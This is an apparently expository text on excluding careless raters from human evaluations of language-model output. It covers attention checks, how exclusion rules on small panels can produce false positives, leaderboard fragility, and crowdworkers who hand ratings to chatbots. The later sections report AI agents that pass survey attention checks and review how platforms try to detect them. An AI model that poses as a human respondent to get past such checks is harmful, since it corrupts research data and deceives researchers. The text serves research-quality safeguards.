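### When plain exclusion is valid

*On the Statistical Analysis of Studies With Attention Checks* (2025) sets out when researchers can simply exclude inattentive people from a randomised experiment. It treats an attention check as a way to find people whose answers contain no measurement error. Exclusion may then give a biased result in two situations:

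1. The outcome affects attention. A rater who dislikes a story may stop reading because of it.
2. Something else affects both attention and the outcome. In the example, strict raters gave lower scores and were more likely to skim.

Neither situation would arise if raters became inattentive only because of random interruptions, such as a phone call. The paper describes the second situation as likely in many studies and recommends controlling for whatever affects both attention and the outcome.

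Controlling for strictness works in the example if the team measured it beforehand. Lenient raters who stayed give both systems a 4, and strict raters who stayed give both a 2. Comparing equally strict raters therefore gives a difference of 0, although System B has fewer strict raters left. But if tiredness or poor English also affects both skimming and scores, the team has to measure that too. Controlling for strictness also would not solve the first problem, because even a lenient rater can dislike a particular story.

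The method also depends on the check being accurate. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, criticise the assumption that everyone who passes is attentive. They propose a method that uses at least three imperfect checks and excludes nobody. If the checks' errors are unrelated, any tendency for the same people to pass all of them must come from attention. Researchers can therefore use the pattern of passes and failures to estimate how accurate each check is and what share of people were attentive.

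Suppose 80% of a panel is attentive, and attentive people pass each of three checks 90% of the time while inattentive people pass each one 20% of the time. About 58% of the panel will pass all three, so a team that counted only those people as attentive would greatly underestimate the share who are. In an experiment on spotting false news, 66% of the treated group answered all three comprehension questions correctly, and Nakamura and Imai estimate that a higher share had taken in the advice.

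Their method then divides the full-sample difference by the estimated attentive share. If the difference is 0.30 and 80% of people are attentive, the difference among attentive people is 0.30 / 0.80, or about 0.38. This reverses the dilution formula (1 − c)d and relies on a similar assumption, that the treatment has no average effect on people who would be inattentive in either condition. It also assumes that the treatment never makes anyone less attentive than the control does.

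Inattention must be the only cause of failure that the three checks share, unless the team has measured any others. For example, raters with poor English might misread all three, and the method would then count some careful people as inattentive. The method also doesn't remove the effect of boredom. If skimmers in the example choose at random, the full sample gives System B a false lead of 0.15, and dividing by System A's attentive share of 0.9 raises it to 0.17.

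## Small panels: when one excluded rater decides the result

In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) recruited eight German speakers through Prolific to label comments under political parties' TikTok videos, and removed two of the eight after a qualification test. People wrote the comments, but the screening worked as it would for machine-written text. Raters answered two yes-or-no questions about each comment: whether it referred to immigrants or immigration, and whether it portrayed them negatively.

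The test had 50 comments, mixed with instructed-response items that specified both answers. One of the two removed raters passed two of three checks (67%), below the 80% pass mark. The other passed the checks, but their agreement with the rest of the panel on the second question was not far above chance (average Cohen's kappa 0.13).

### Two passes out of three

With three checks, a pass mark of 80% allows no mistakes. If an attentive rater passes each check 90% of the time, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. In a panel of eight attentive raters, there is a 92% chance that at least one fails the screening. The 90% assumption is realistic, since the six raters who stayed passed between 83% and 100% of their checks.

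A random clicker passes a check only a quarter of the time, because both answers have to be right, and so passes exactly two of the three checks 14% of the time. An attentive rater gets that score 24% of the time, so the result slightly favours attention over random clicking. However, someone who reads only some of the comments, and so has a two-thirds chance of passing each check, would get that score 44% of the time. The exclusion may therefore still have been correct.

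The number of checks matters as much as the pass mark:

| Checks | Passes needed for 80% | Attentive raters removed | Random clickers who stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 19% | 6% |
| 3 | 3 | 27% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 4 | 34% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 4 | 8% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 8 | 7% | under 0.1% |

Allowing one miss on five attention checks lets through the same share of random clickers as requiring a perfect score on three, but it removes far fewer attentive raters.

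### Why removing dissenters always raises agreement

The paper states a pass mark for the attention checks but none for agreement. A kappa of 0.13 is low, and the rater may well have been clicking at random or have misunderstood the question. But higher agreement after such a removal is no evidence that the removal was right. Suppose a panel of n raters has an average kappa of M across all pairs, and one rater averages m with the others. Without that rater, the panel's average is

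M + 2(M − m) / (n − 2)

This is higher than M whenever m is below M, whatever the reason for the disagreement. The filter selects for the agreement that the team then measures, as filtering against a model's scores also does.

The six remaining raters then labelled 200 comments in a pilot, and their average kappa was 0.49. The rater who agreed least with the others averaged 0.37. Hakimi and colleagues removed nobody at this stage, but dropping that rater would have raised the panel's average to 0.55. Dropping whoever agreed least among the remaining five would have raised it to 0.60, and one more removal would have left three raters with an average of 0.70, all without making anyone's labels more accurate.

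The first rater excluded would probably not have been careless. All six raters passed every attention check in the main round, and this rater's average kappa was 0.39, the same as another rater's and close to the 0.41 that two others had.

The second rater removed disagreed with the others in a consistent way. This rater labelled 65% of the comments about the welfare state and economic competition as hostile to immigrants, compared with 18% to 33% for the others, but was close to the others on comments that only expressed support for the far-right party AfD. Removing this rater alone would have lowered the average share of comments that raters labelled hostile from 23.7% to 21.1%, and left about 630 comments without any label, because 3,800 of the 5,000 comments had only one rater.

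An outside standard gives better evidence than the panel's own average. An independent expert labelled 120 of the comments without seeing the panel's labels and agreed with the majority on 88% of them, and on 96% of those where the panel was unanimous. Unanimous comments would make good test items, since a rater who gets them wrong is probably careless or confused.

### Eight raters and three time limits

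Removing a rater can also decide which system wins. Suppose eight raters each compare 20 pairs of short replies from systems A and B. They score each pair from −2 (B is much better) to 2 (A is much better), and the team averages each rater's scores.

| Minutes taken | Rater's mean preference for A | Panel's mean without this rater | p without this rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
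| 21 | 0.7 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| 19 | 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 18 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 16 | 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| 14 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| 9 | −0.2 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| 7 | −0.6 | 0.46 | 0.014 |

With all eight raters included, the mean is 0.33, and a t-test gives a p-value of about 0.11. If people had no preference on average, chance would produce a mean at least this far from 0 about 11% of the time. When raters are removed one at a time, p falls below the usual threshold of 0.05 in only one of the eight cases.

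If the two replies in a pair total about 80 words, an average reader needs 18 seconds to read them, or about 6 minutes for all 20 pairs. A team could easily defend a minimum of 6 minutes, 8 minutes (which allows 6 seconds for each decision), or 10 minutes (which allows 12).

| Minimum time | Raters left | Mean preference for A | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 8 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 8 minutes | 7 | 0.46 | 0.014 |
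| 10 minutes | 6 | 0.57 | 0.001 |

Excluding raters strengthens the result here, although discarding data normally weakens one. Because the excluded raters' scores are far from the others', the mean rises and the standard deviation between raters falls from 0.49 to 0.35 and then to 0.22.

The 7-minute rater may not have been careless. Someone clicking at random would average −0.6 or lower only about 3% of the time, since random clicks average about 0. A score of −0.6 looks more like a real preference for system B, perhaps from a fast reader. The 9-minute rater's −0.2 could easily come from random clicking, but with only that person removed, the result is still not significant.

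Removing one rater moves the mean by the distance between the mean and that rater's score, divided by the number of raters who remain. For the 7-minute rater, that is 0.925 / 7, or 0.13. In a panel of 100 with the same mean, removing the same rater would move it by less than 0.01.

### How a choice of rules produces false positives

If a team picks the cut-off after seeing these results, the p-value no longer has its usual meaning, because it is calculated as if the team would have run the same test whatever the ratings had been.

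The sign test, a simpler test that counts only how many raters prefer each system, shows how large the problem can be. Suppose the two systems are equally good, so each rater is equally likely to prefer A or B. With eight raters, the result is significant only if all eight agree, which happens by chance 2 times in 256. With six, all six must agree, which happens 2 times in 64.

Now suppose the team has four possible rules, based on completion time, an attention check, straight-lining and a repeated item. Each rule flags a different two of the eight raters, for reasons that have nothing to do with their preferences. If the team tries all four, it will find a significant result in any of these cases:

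1. All eight raters agree (1 pattern for each system).
2. One rater dissents, since one of the rules is sure to remove that rater (8 patterns).
3. Two raters dissent and the same rule happens to flag both (4 patterns).

That makes 13 patterns in favour of each system, or 26 out of 256.

| What the team does | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|
| Keeps all eight raters | 0.8% |
| Removes two raters by a rule fixed beforehand | 3.1% |
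| Tries four rules and reports whichever gives a significant result | 10.2% |
| Removes up to two raters of its choice | 28.9% |

The last row shows what would happen if a team treated disagreement itself as a sign of carelessness. In the invented panel, six raters prefer A and two prefer B. The sign test gives p = 0.29 with all eight raters and p = 0.03 without the two who prefer B.

A team can bias its result without meaning to cheat if it looks for careless raters only when the first analysis doesn't give the expected result. Every panel has a fastest rater, so the team can always find someone to exclude. One safeguard is to have a colleague decide on exclusions from the times and attention checks alone, without seeing which system each rater preferred. This works even after the team has collected the data, as long as the colleague doesn't revise the decision later.

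### Two votes out of 57,477

Even with many ratings, a result can be unstable if the difference between the systems is tiny. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website, enter a prompt, read answers from two language models and vote for the better one or a tie. Huang, Shen and colleagues found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) that removing two of 57,477 votes changed the top-ranked model.

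The website ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives each one a score. If two models have scores a and b, the estimated chance that the first wins a vote between them is

1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The fitted scores are the ones that best match all the votes.

To find the two most damaging votes by brute force, the researchers would have had to recalculate the ranking for about 1.65 billion pairs of votes. They used a shortcut:

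1. Calculate the scores from all the votes.
2. Estimate how much each vote contributes to the lead of one model over a close rival.
3. Remove the few votes that contribute most.
4. Recalculate the scores exactly and check whether the order has changed.

The last step confirms every change the method reports. But the estimates can miss a damaging set of votes, so finding none does not prove that a ranking is stable. The check takes less than three minutes on a personal computer for about 50,000 votes.

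The two votes put one version of GPT-4 ahead of another. The second-place version lost both, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets carry unusual weight because, when a model has a 95% chance of winning, one loss lowers its score about as much as 19 wins raise it.

A language model reviewed the two votes and labeled both as atypical of what users prefer. They may have been careless clicks, or those visitors may have preferred the weaker models' answers. A rule that excluded votes that contradict the overall ranking would remove votes like these, and here it would have changed the winner.

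The same check on other rankings shows that more votes do not necessarily make first place safer:

| Ranking | Votes or games | Removals that change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena (building web pages) | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (answers using web search) | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
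| MT-bench, human raters | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

MT-bench has the fewest votes in the table but the most stable winner. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because experts rated answers to 80 carefully designed questions. It also compares only six models, so the top two may be further apart. Careless voting can't explain why the basketball ranking is fragile. When two competitors are almost level, a handful of results decides which one comes first.

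These are worst cases, in which someone chooses which votes to remove to change the result. When the researchers instead removed 1% of Chatbot Arena's votes at random, about 575 votes, the same model stayed on top in 77 of 100 trials. It stayed on top in 97 when they removed 0.1%. A filter unrelated to the outcome is therefore much less likely to change the result than the two-vote figure suggests, although a change in 23 of 100 trials is still a lot for a leaderboard.

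Chatbot Arena also publishes a ranking that lets models share a place when their margins of error overlap. Changing which models shared first place took 29 votes, still only 0.05% of the total. But a team that reports a shared first place avoids presenting a near-tie as a victory.

### Fixing the rule beforehand

With a preregistered rule, researchers can't choose the cut-off after collecting the ratings. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, studied replies telling people that they had behaved badly. They tested whether readers prefer versions that engage more with the person's point of view but keep the same verdict. Each of 200 Prolific participants read about five situations and compared two replies to each.

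The survey was meant to take 10 to 12 minutes, and the preregistration excluded anyone who finished in under four. It also excluded anyone who failed a check at the end, which asked them to recall a situation they had just read about. Four people failed the check and the researchers removed them, leaving 196. The time limit alone would have kept all four, because nobody finished in under four minutes.

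Even in the most extreme case, including these four people would not change the conclusion. The other 196 readers rated the rewritten versions of human replies 1.50 points higher than the originals on a seven-point scale. If the four had given every original the top score and every rewrite the bottom one, a difference of −6, including them would lower the result to about (196 × 1.50 − 4 × 6) / 200, or 1.35.

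For replies written by language models, the rewrites scored only 0.13 points higher. The same extreme assumption would reduce that to about 0.01. The four excluded raters are very unlikely to have all answered this way, and if they had no preference, the result would still round to 0.13. But the example shows that excluding 2% of a panel is harmless only if the effect is large enough.

Preregistration also doesn't remove the bias that arises when the texts themselves affect which raters fail the check. A preregistered rule may still leave room for judgement, such as whether a vague recollection counts as a pass, and a team can't write rules for problems it did not foresee.

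### Reporting results under several rules

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* shows one way to handle an unforeseen problem. The 165 crowdworkers in its final sample each gave yes-or-no labels to 20 political texts. Three gave the same answer to all 20. The preregistration had no rule about straight-lining, so the researchers kept the three in the main analysis and also reported the results without them. They then removed six more people whose scores on an automated test suggested they might be bots.

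| Result | 165 people | 162 people | 156 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| How strongly disagreement among crowdworkers rises with disagreement among language models (slope) | 0.339 | 0.343 | Not calculated |
| Models' lead over crowdworkers in agreement with three researchers (alpha) | 0.129 | 0.120 | Not calculated |
| Effect of clearer instructions on disagreement | −0.131 (p = 0.005) | −0.131 (p = 0.005) | −0.117 (p = 0.011) |

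Two results are missing because they need the bot scores, which the anonymised data did not include. Excluding the straight-liners hardly changed the slope. Excluding the suspected bots shrank the effect of clearer instructions by about 11%, probably because only 10 people had the original instructions and 12 had the clearer ones. A study of 165 people can contain a very small panel, where a few exclusions can matter more than the total suggests.

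Similar results under several exclusion rules are most reassuring when the rules remove different raters, because four time limits that exclude the same two raters amount to one test. If the results differ, readers need to know which main rule the team chose beforehand. In the invented panel, a team that had preregistered the 6-minute minimum would report p = 0.11 as its main result and add that stricter limits give 0.014 and 0.001.

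Researchers with a small panel can also report the result with each rater left out in turn. For the invented panel, the mean then ranges from 0.24 to 0.46 and p from 0.22 to 0.014. Readers can see from these figures that excluding the 7-minute rater changes whether the result is significant, but not whether that rater was careless.

Leaving out one rater at a time can also miss a problem that two raters share. Suppose the 9-minute rater had also scored −0.6. With everyone included, p would be about 0.22. Removing either of the two fast raters would lower it only to 0.07, so no single removal would make the result significant, but removing both would lower it to 0.001. Eight raters form only 28 pairs, so a team can easily check them all.

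### Replacing excluded raters

A team can recruit new raters to replace those it excluded. This restores the panel's size, but the replacements have to pass the same filter, so the panel still lacks the kinds of people the filter removes.

Suppose that quick readers in the invented panel really do tend to prefer system B. A team with a 10-minute minimum removes two of them and recruits two slower people, who like A about as much as the other six. The mean stays near 0.57 and p falls below 0.001. The panel has eight raters again, but the result still reflects only slow readers' preferences, and the lower p-value makes it look more certain.

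Replacing excluded raters also lets the team choose when to stop recruiting. If it checks the result after each new rater and stops once p drops below 0.05, false positives become more common, just as they do when it tries several cut-offs. The team should set the final number of raters in advance and wait until it reaches that number before analysing the ratings. Replacement may be impossible for a panel of specialists if the team has already asked everyone who is qualified.

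In a study where crowdworkers labeled political texts, the researchers planned for about 150 people, 10 for each of 15 tasks. Random assignment left some tasks short, so they kept recruiting for those tasks until each had at least 10, which brought the total to 165. Only people who passed the attention checks counted towards that total. The paper reports that "numerous respondents" failed but gives no number, so readers can't tell whether the final panel includes nearly everyone who started or only a select part of them.

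## Raters who use AI

A rater can give a story to a chatbot, ask it for a score and enter that score. This differs from inattention because the chatbot has processed the whole story and its score may be sensible. But the score isn't a human judgment, and in a study of AI-generated text, it means one language model is rating another's output.

Ordinary screening looks for signs that a rater did not read the text, but a rater who relies on a chatbot may pass every attention check, take a plausible time and give suitably varied scores. Making the control items harder may not help, because an item that most people fail, as in the hotel study, can be easy for a model.

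*Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of AI use. A person may ask a chatbot for help with some answers. A person may also give the survey link to an AI agent, a program that can operate a website, and have it complete the survey. Or an agent may hold its own account on a recruitment platform and take surveys with nobody involved. Evidence of one kind of use does not show that the others happen.

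### What time and attention checks reveal

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy. They recorded copying and pasting, and asked at the end whether people had used AI. Among the 199 who could copy and paste freely, they identified 46 suspected AI users from these two signals. The suspected users took a median of 607 seconds on the survey, compared with 372 for everyone else. The difference was not statistically significant, but it gives no reason to expect that a minimum time would catch people who use AI.

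Of the suspected AI users, 67% answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the other participants. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered it correctly when Xu and Malkin tried them, so many of the suspected users probably used a chatbot only for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest. However, the totals imply that 41 of the 46 suspected users came from Mechanical Turk, while most of the participants not under suspicion came from Prolific. The gap may therefore reflect the difference between platforms as much as the effect of AI.

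In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (2026), about 9% of 928 Prolific participants gave written answers that their keystrokes could not account for, which suggests that they used AI or had other outside help. They outperformed the other participants by up to 1.5 standard deviations, so a qualification test that admits only the best scorers could favour such people.

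Unusual response times don't identify AI either. One research team suggested that odd patterns in its timing data might mean that bots had entered a Prolific study. Another researcher then compared the data with results from a similar offline task, and the team conceded in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* (2026) that the patterns were not enough to show that bots had taken part.

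### What a chatbot's scores do to a result

Random clicking shrinks the difference between two systems, but a chatbot has preferences of its own. Let d be the difference that people would find, m the difference that the chatbot would find, and a the share of raters who enter the chatbot's scores. The panel's difference is then

(1 − a)d + am

If people rate two systems equally on average but a chatbot scores system A 0.8 points higher, a panel in which a quarter of the raters submit the chatbot's scores will wrongly show A ahead by 0.2 points.

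*Whose Assessment of Distress?* (Aquilina, Li and Lin, 2026) asked 321 Prolific participants how much distress the writers of Reddit posts were expressing, then compared their answers with those of language models. Where people saw little or no distress, the open-weight models (those anyone can download) matched their answers only 31% to 44% of the time, mostly because the models overestimated it. If some raters had consulted such a model, the panel would have reported more distress, and the models would have seemed closer to human opinion than they are. Claude Opus 4 was more conservative, so the direction of the error would depend on the chatbot.

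An experiment that openly gave raters AI suggestions shows that this can happen without any sign of carelessness. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label the themes in excerpts from community conversations, and showed some of them labels suggested by a language model. Those raters moved strongly towards the suggestions, and the models scored significantly higher when tested against the resulting labels.

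The raters who saw suggestions were no faster than those who didn't. In the main dataset they averaged 66 to 91 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 for raters without suggestions, although they also had an extra question to answer. They failed the comprehension checks about as often as the others, so neither a time limit nor those checks would have shown that the model had influenced them.

Filters based on agreement may even favour AI users. If two raters in a panel of three consult the same chatbot, they will probably agree, and the third will look careless. A filter that compares raters' scores with a language model's, like the one in the empathy study, has the same weakness.

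### Can platforms detect AI agents?

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. Passing every such check is therefore no longer evidence that a person answered. The result does not show how many AI agents take part in real studies. Rothschild and colleagues add that passing a survey's checks is easier than keeping an account on a platform that monitors its members over time.

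*Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) describes a study led by Andrew Gordon, a researcher at Prolific, on whether AI agents can be detected. The company ran five agents through a survey 25 times each and compared them with people who had the highest approval ratings on its platform. People passed the ordinary attention checks 86% of the time and agents 68%. At those rates, if 10 of 1,000 respondents were agents, the checks would flag about 3 agents and 139 people.

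Prolific's own detection tool did far better. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that it flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI and none of the 124 completed by people. With only 124 human surveys, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, and the five AI agents tested may not represent those a cheater would use.

Gordon's team then used the tool in a survey of 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms. According to *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), it flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% elsewhere. The flagged responses looked more like those of scripted bots than of language models. Differences between platforms in the quality of human respondents were a much larger problem.

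Prolific has an interest in this result. It made the tool, funded the study and employs two of the authors, and a third used to advise the company. Westwood told Retraction Watch that he had declined an invitation to collaborate. He pointed to Prolific's financial stake and said nobody could verify the claims because the company had not made its tool available to outside researchers. Rothschild and colleagues, who include Gordon, object in turn that Westwood has withheld his code.

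In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) first gave their tests for detecting AI agents to 211 people in person, to learn how often real people fail them. They discarded several tests that more than 16% of people failed. Every commercial agent working from simple instructions failed at least one of the five remaining tests, compared with 2.4% of people.

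| Source of respondents | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Five other platforms | 9% to 20% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

The difference between Prolific participants and the people tested in person was not statistically significant. This supports Gordon's view that agents are rare on Prolific, but it does not support his low figures for every other platform. Some of the people who failed online may have been humans looking up or pasting answers. The tests may also miss people who consult a chatbot but fill in the survey themselves.

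Screening with these tests changed at least one result. Respondents rated how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The Mechanical Turk sample averaged 2.33, compared with 0.86 for people tested in person. After the researchers removed everyone who failed the tests, the averages were 1.22 and 0.85, and the difference was no longer significant.

### One percent of 712,930 submissions

The most direct evidence on people who consult a chatbot comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). It studied 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly and had donated their chat histories for earlier research. The workers also supplied their Prolific records, which covered 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. The researchers looked for ChatGPT messages sent during each submission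 and used a language model to judge whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of an answer.

Workers had used ChatGPT to help with 7,100 submissions, or 1.00%. Most workers (68%) had done this at least once, but 21 of them, about 5%, accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The rate didn't rise over the three years.

People also use AI for rating tasks. About 55% of the AI-assisted submissions involved a subjective answer, such as an attitude, a preference or an evaluation, and about 53% involved a fixed-choice or exact answer, such as a rating. Prolific's optional detector for chatbot use covers only open-ended questions, so it would not check those answers. Researchers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions for payment, almost the same share as for the rest.

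The sample can show that AI use was rare across the ordinary work of these 408 people. It can't give the rate for Prolific as a whole, and the possible errors run in both directions:

- People who use ChatGPT less than weekly were left out, which probably makes the estimate too high. In a separate survey of Prolific workers, about 63% used it at least weekly.
- Three quarters of the 408 also used another chatbot more than once a month, and the researchers did not see those conversations.
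- Only 767 of 2,884 eligible people completed the original study and donated their chat histories, and those who relied on AI for paid work may have been less willing.
- The histories show what ChatGPT answered, but not what the worker then entered.

The researchers usually could not see a study's rules on AI, so some of the assistance may also have been allowed. The 1% figure is an average over more than 127,000 studies, many of them very different from text evaluations. Assistance was more common in submissions that took longer or paid more, so the rate could be higher when people evaluate long stories.

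### What this means for a panel of ten

If 1% of raters use a chatbot, most panels of ten are unaffected, but a few have a serious problem because each rater supplies a tenth of the ratings. The table shows the chances if each rater is an independent draw.

| Share of submissions with AI assistance | At least one such rater in ten | Two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (the ChatGPT histories without the top 5% of workers) | 4% | under 0.1% |
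| 1% (all the ChatGPT histories) | 10% | 0.4% |
| 9% (the keystroke study) | 61% | 23% |

Suppose nine raters find an average difference of 0.3 points between two systems, and the tenth enters a chatbot's scores, which differ by 1.0 point. The panel's average difference rises to 0.37. A shift of 0.07 points would rarely change the result unless the two systems were nearly tied.

A few workers account for most of the AI use, so removing them would in principle remove most of the problem. Sehgal and colleagues recommend that platforms find these workers by combining quality signals from many studies. A researcher with ten raters can't do this, because one short session reveals little about a person's habits.

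Even the workers who used ChatGPT most did most of their work without it. The published figures imply that the top 21 made about 82,000 submissions and used ChatGPT in about 5.5% of them. Banning all 21 would have removed about 17 unassisted submissions for every assisted one. Some may have used ChatGPT much more than others, or mainly for certain kinds of task.

If a team hires the same ten raters for study after study and one of them regularly uses a chatbot to judge text, the same bias can enter every study. Repeating a study with the same panel will not expose it.

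### What researchers notice and do

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk et al., 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI use. That share doesn't show how common AI use is, because researchers worried about the problem were more likely to respond, and others may have missed it.

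Among those 44, the most common signs were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion, each mentioned by 64%. Neither is much help in a rating task, because numeric scores have no writing style and the suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's survey were, if anything, slow.

Of the 44 respondents, 93% had expected AI use before they collected their data, and about three quarters of those took precautions, most often warnings and attention checks. When they found suspicious answers, 57% excluded them, 27% kept them with a label and 14% kept them without special treatment. (Respondents could choose more than one option.) Velutharambath and colleagues advise researchers to publish their exclusion rules and to compare the results before and after filtering.

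Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used AI to fill in parts of this very survey. Nobody had asked them not to.

### Safeguards for rating tasks

**Explicit bans** are easy to add and make the team's expectations clear to honest raters. When Xu and Malkin asked Prolific participants to agree not to use AI, the number of suspected users fell from 4 in 50 to none in 50, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bans do not stop everyone. Sehgal and colleagues confirmed 61 submissions in which workers used ChatGPT even though the instructions visible in the chat prohibited it. Researchers approved or rejected 60 of these and paid for all 60.

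Asking raters afterwards whether they used AI also takes little effort, but nobody in Xu and Malkin's Prolific samples admitted it, including the people the researchers suspected.

**Copy flags** work best for written answers. A single copy or paste proves little, since 31% of the people in Xu and Malkin's survey did one or the other. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) reports a figure of 45% for a page with an open-ended question in a Prolific pilot. Xu and Malkin flagged people who both copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, or who pasted an answer to every open-ended question. These rules cannot flag raters who only click scores, because they have nothing to paste. Copying a story is a weaker sign, because a second-language reader may want to translate a sentence.

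Requiring a short written reason for some scores would give the flags something to detect, although a rater might use a chatbot only for the reasons or only for the scores. Blocking copy and paste can backfire. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, suspected AI use was lower, but 29% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question.

**Platform checks** are better suited to detecting some kinds of AI use than others. Prolific's newer tool works on every type of question, but it looks for automated activity, so it is designed to catch AI agents, not a person who reads a chatbot's answer and clicks the matching score. Before relying on a platform's check, a team should find out which kinds of AI use it covers. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026) warns that nobody has independently tested platforms' countermeasures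 against people trying to defeat them.

Using supervised raters, or raters the team knows, offers the strongest protection against AI use, and a small panel makes this practical. Ten people who each rate texts for an hour need only ten hours of supervision, in a room or on a video call. One researcher in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues prefers a small in-house group and checks its answers at random. A supervisor could also ask each rater to explain a few scores aloud right after giving them. The explanation should refer to something in the text, but it doesn't have to match the team's opinion.

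Supervision also has drawbacks. It excludes people who can't attend at a fixed time, and colleagues or students may guess which system the team hopes will win. The team should still hide the systems' names from both the raters and the supervisor. Even raters the team knows can get bored and stop reading, so the control items and the time spent on each text remain useful.
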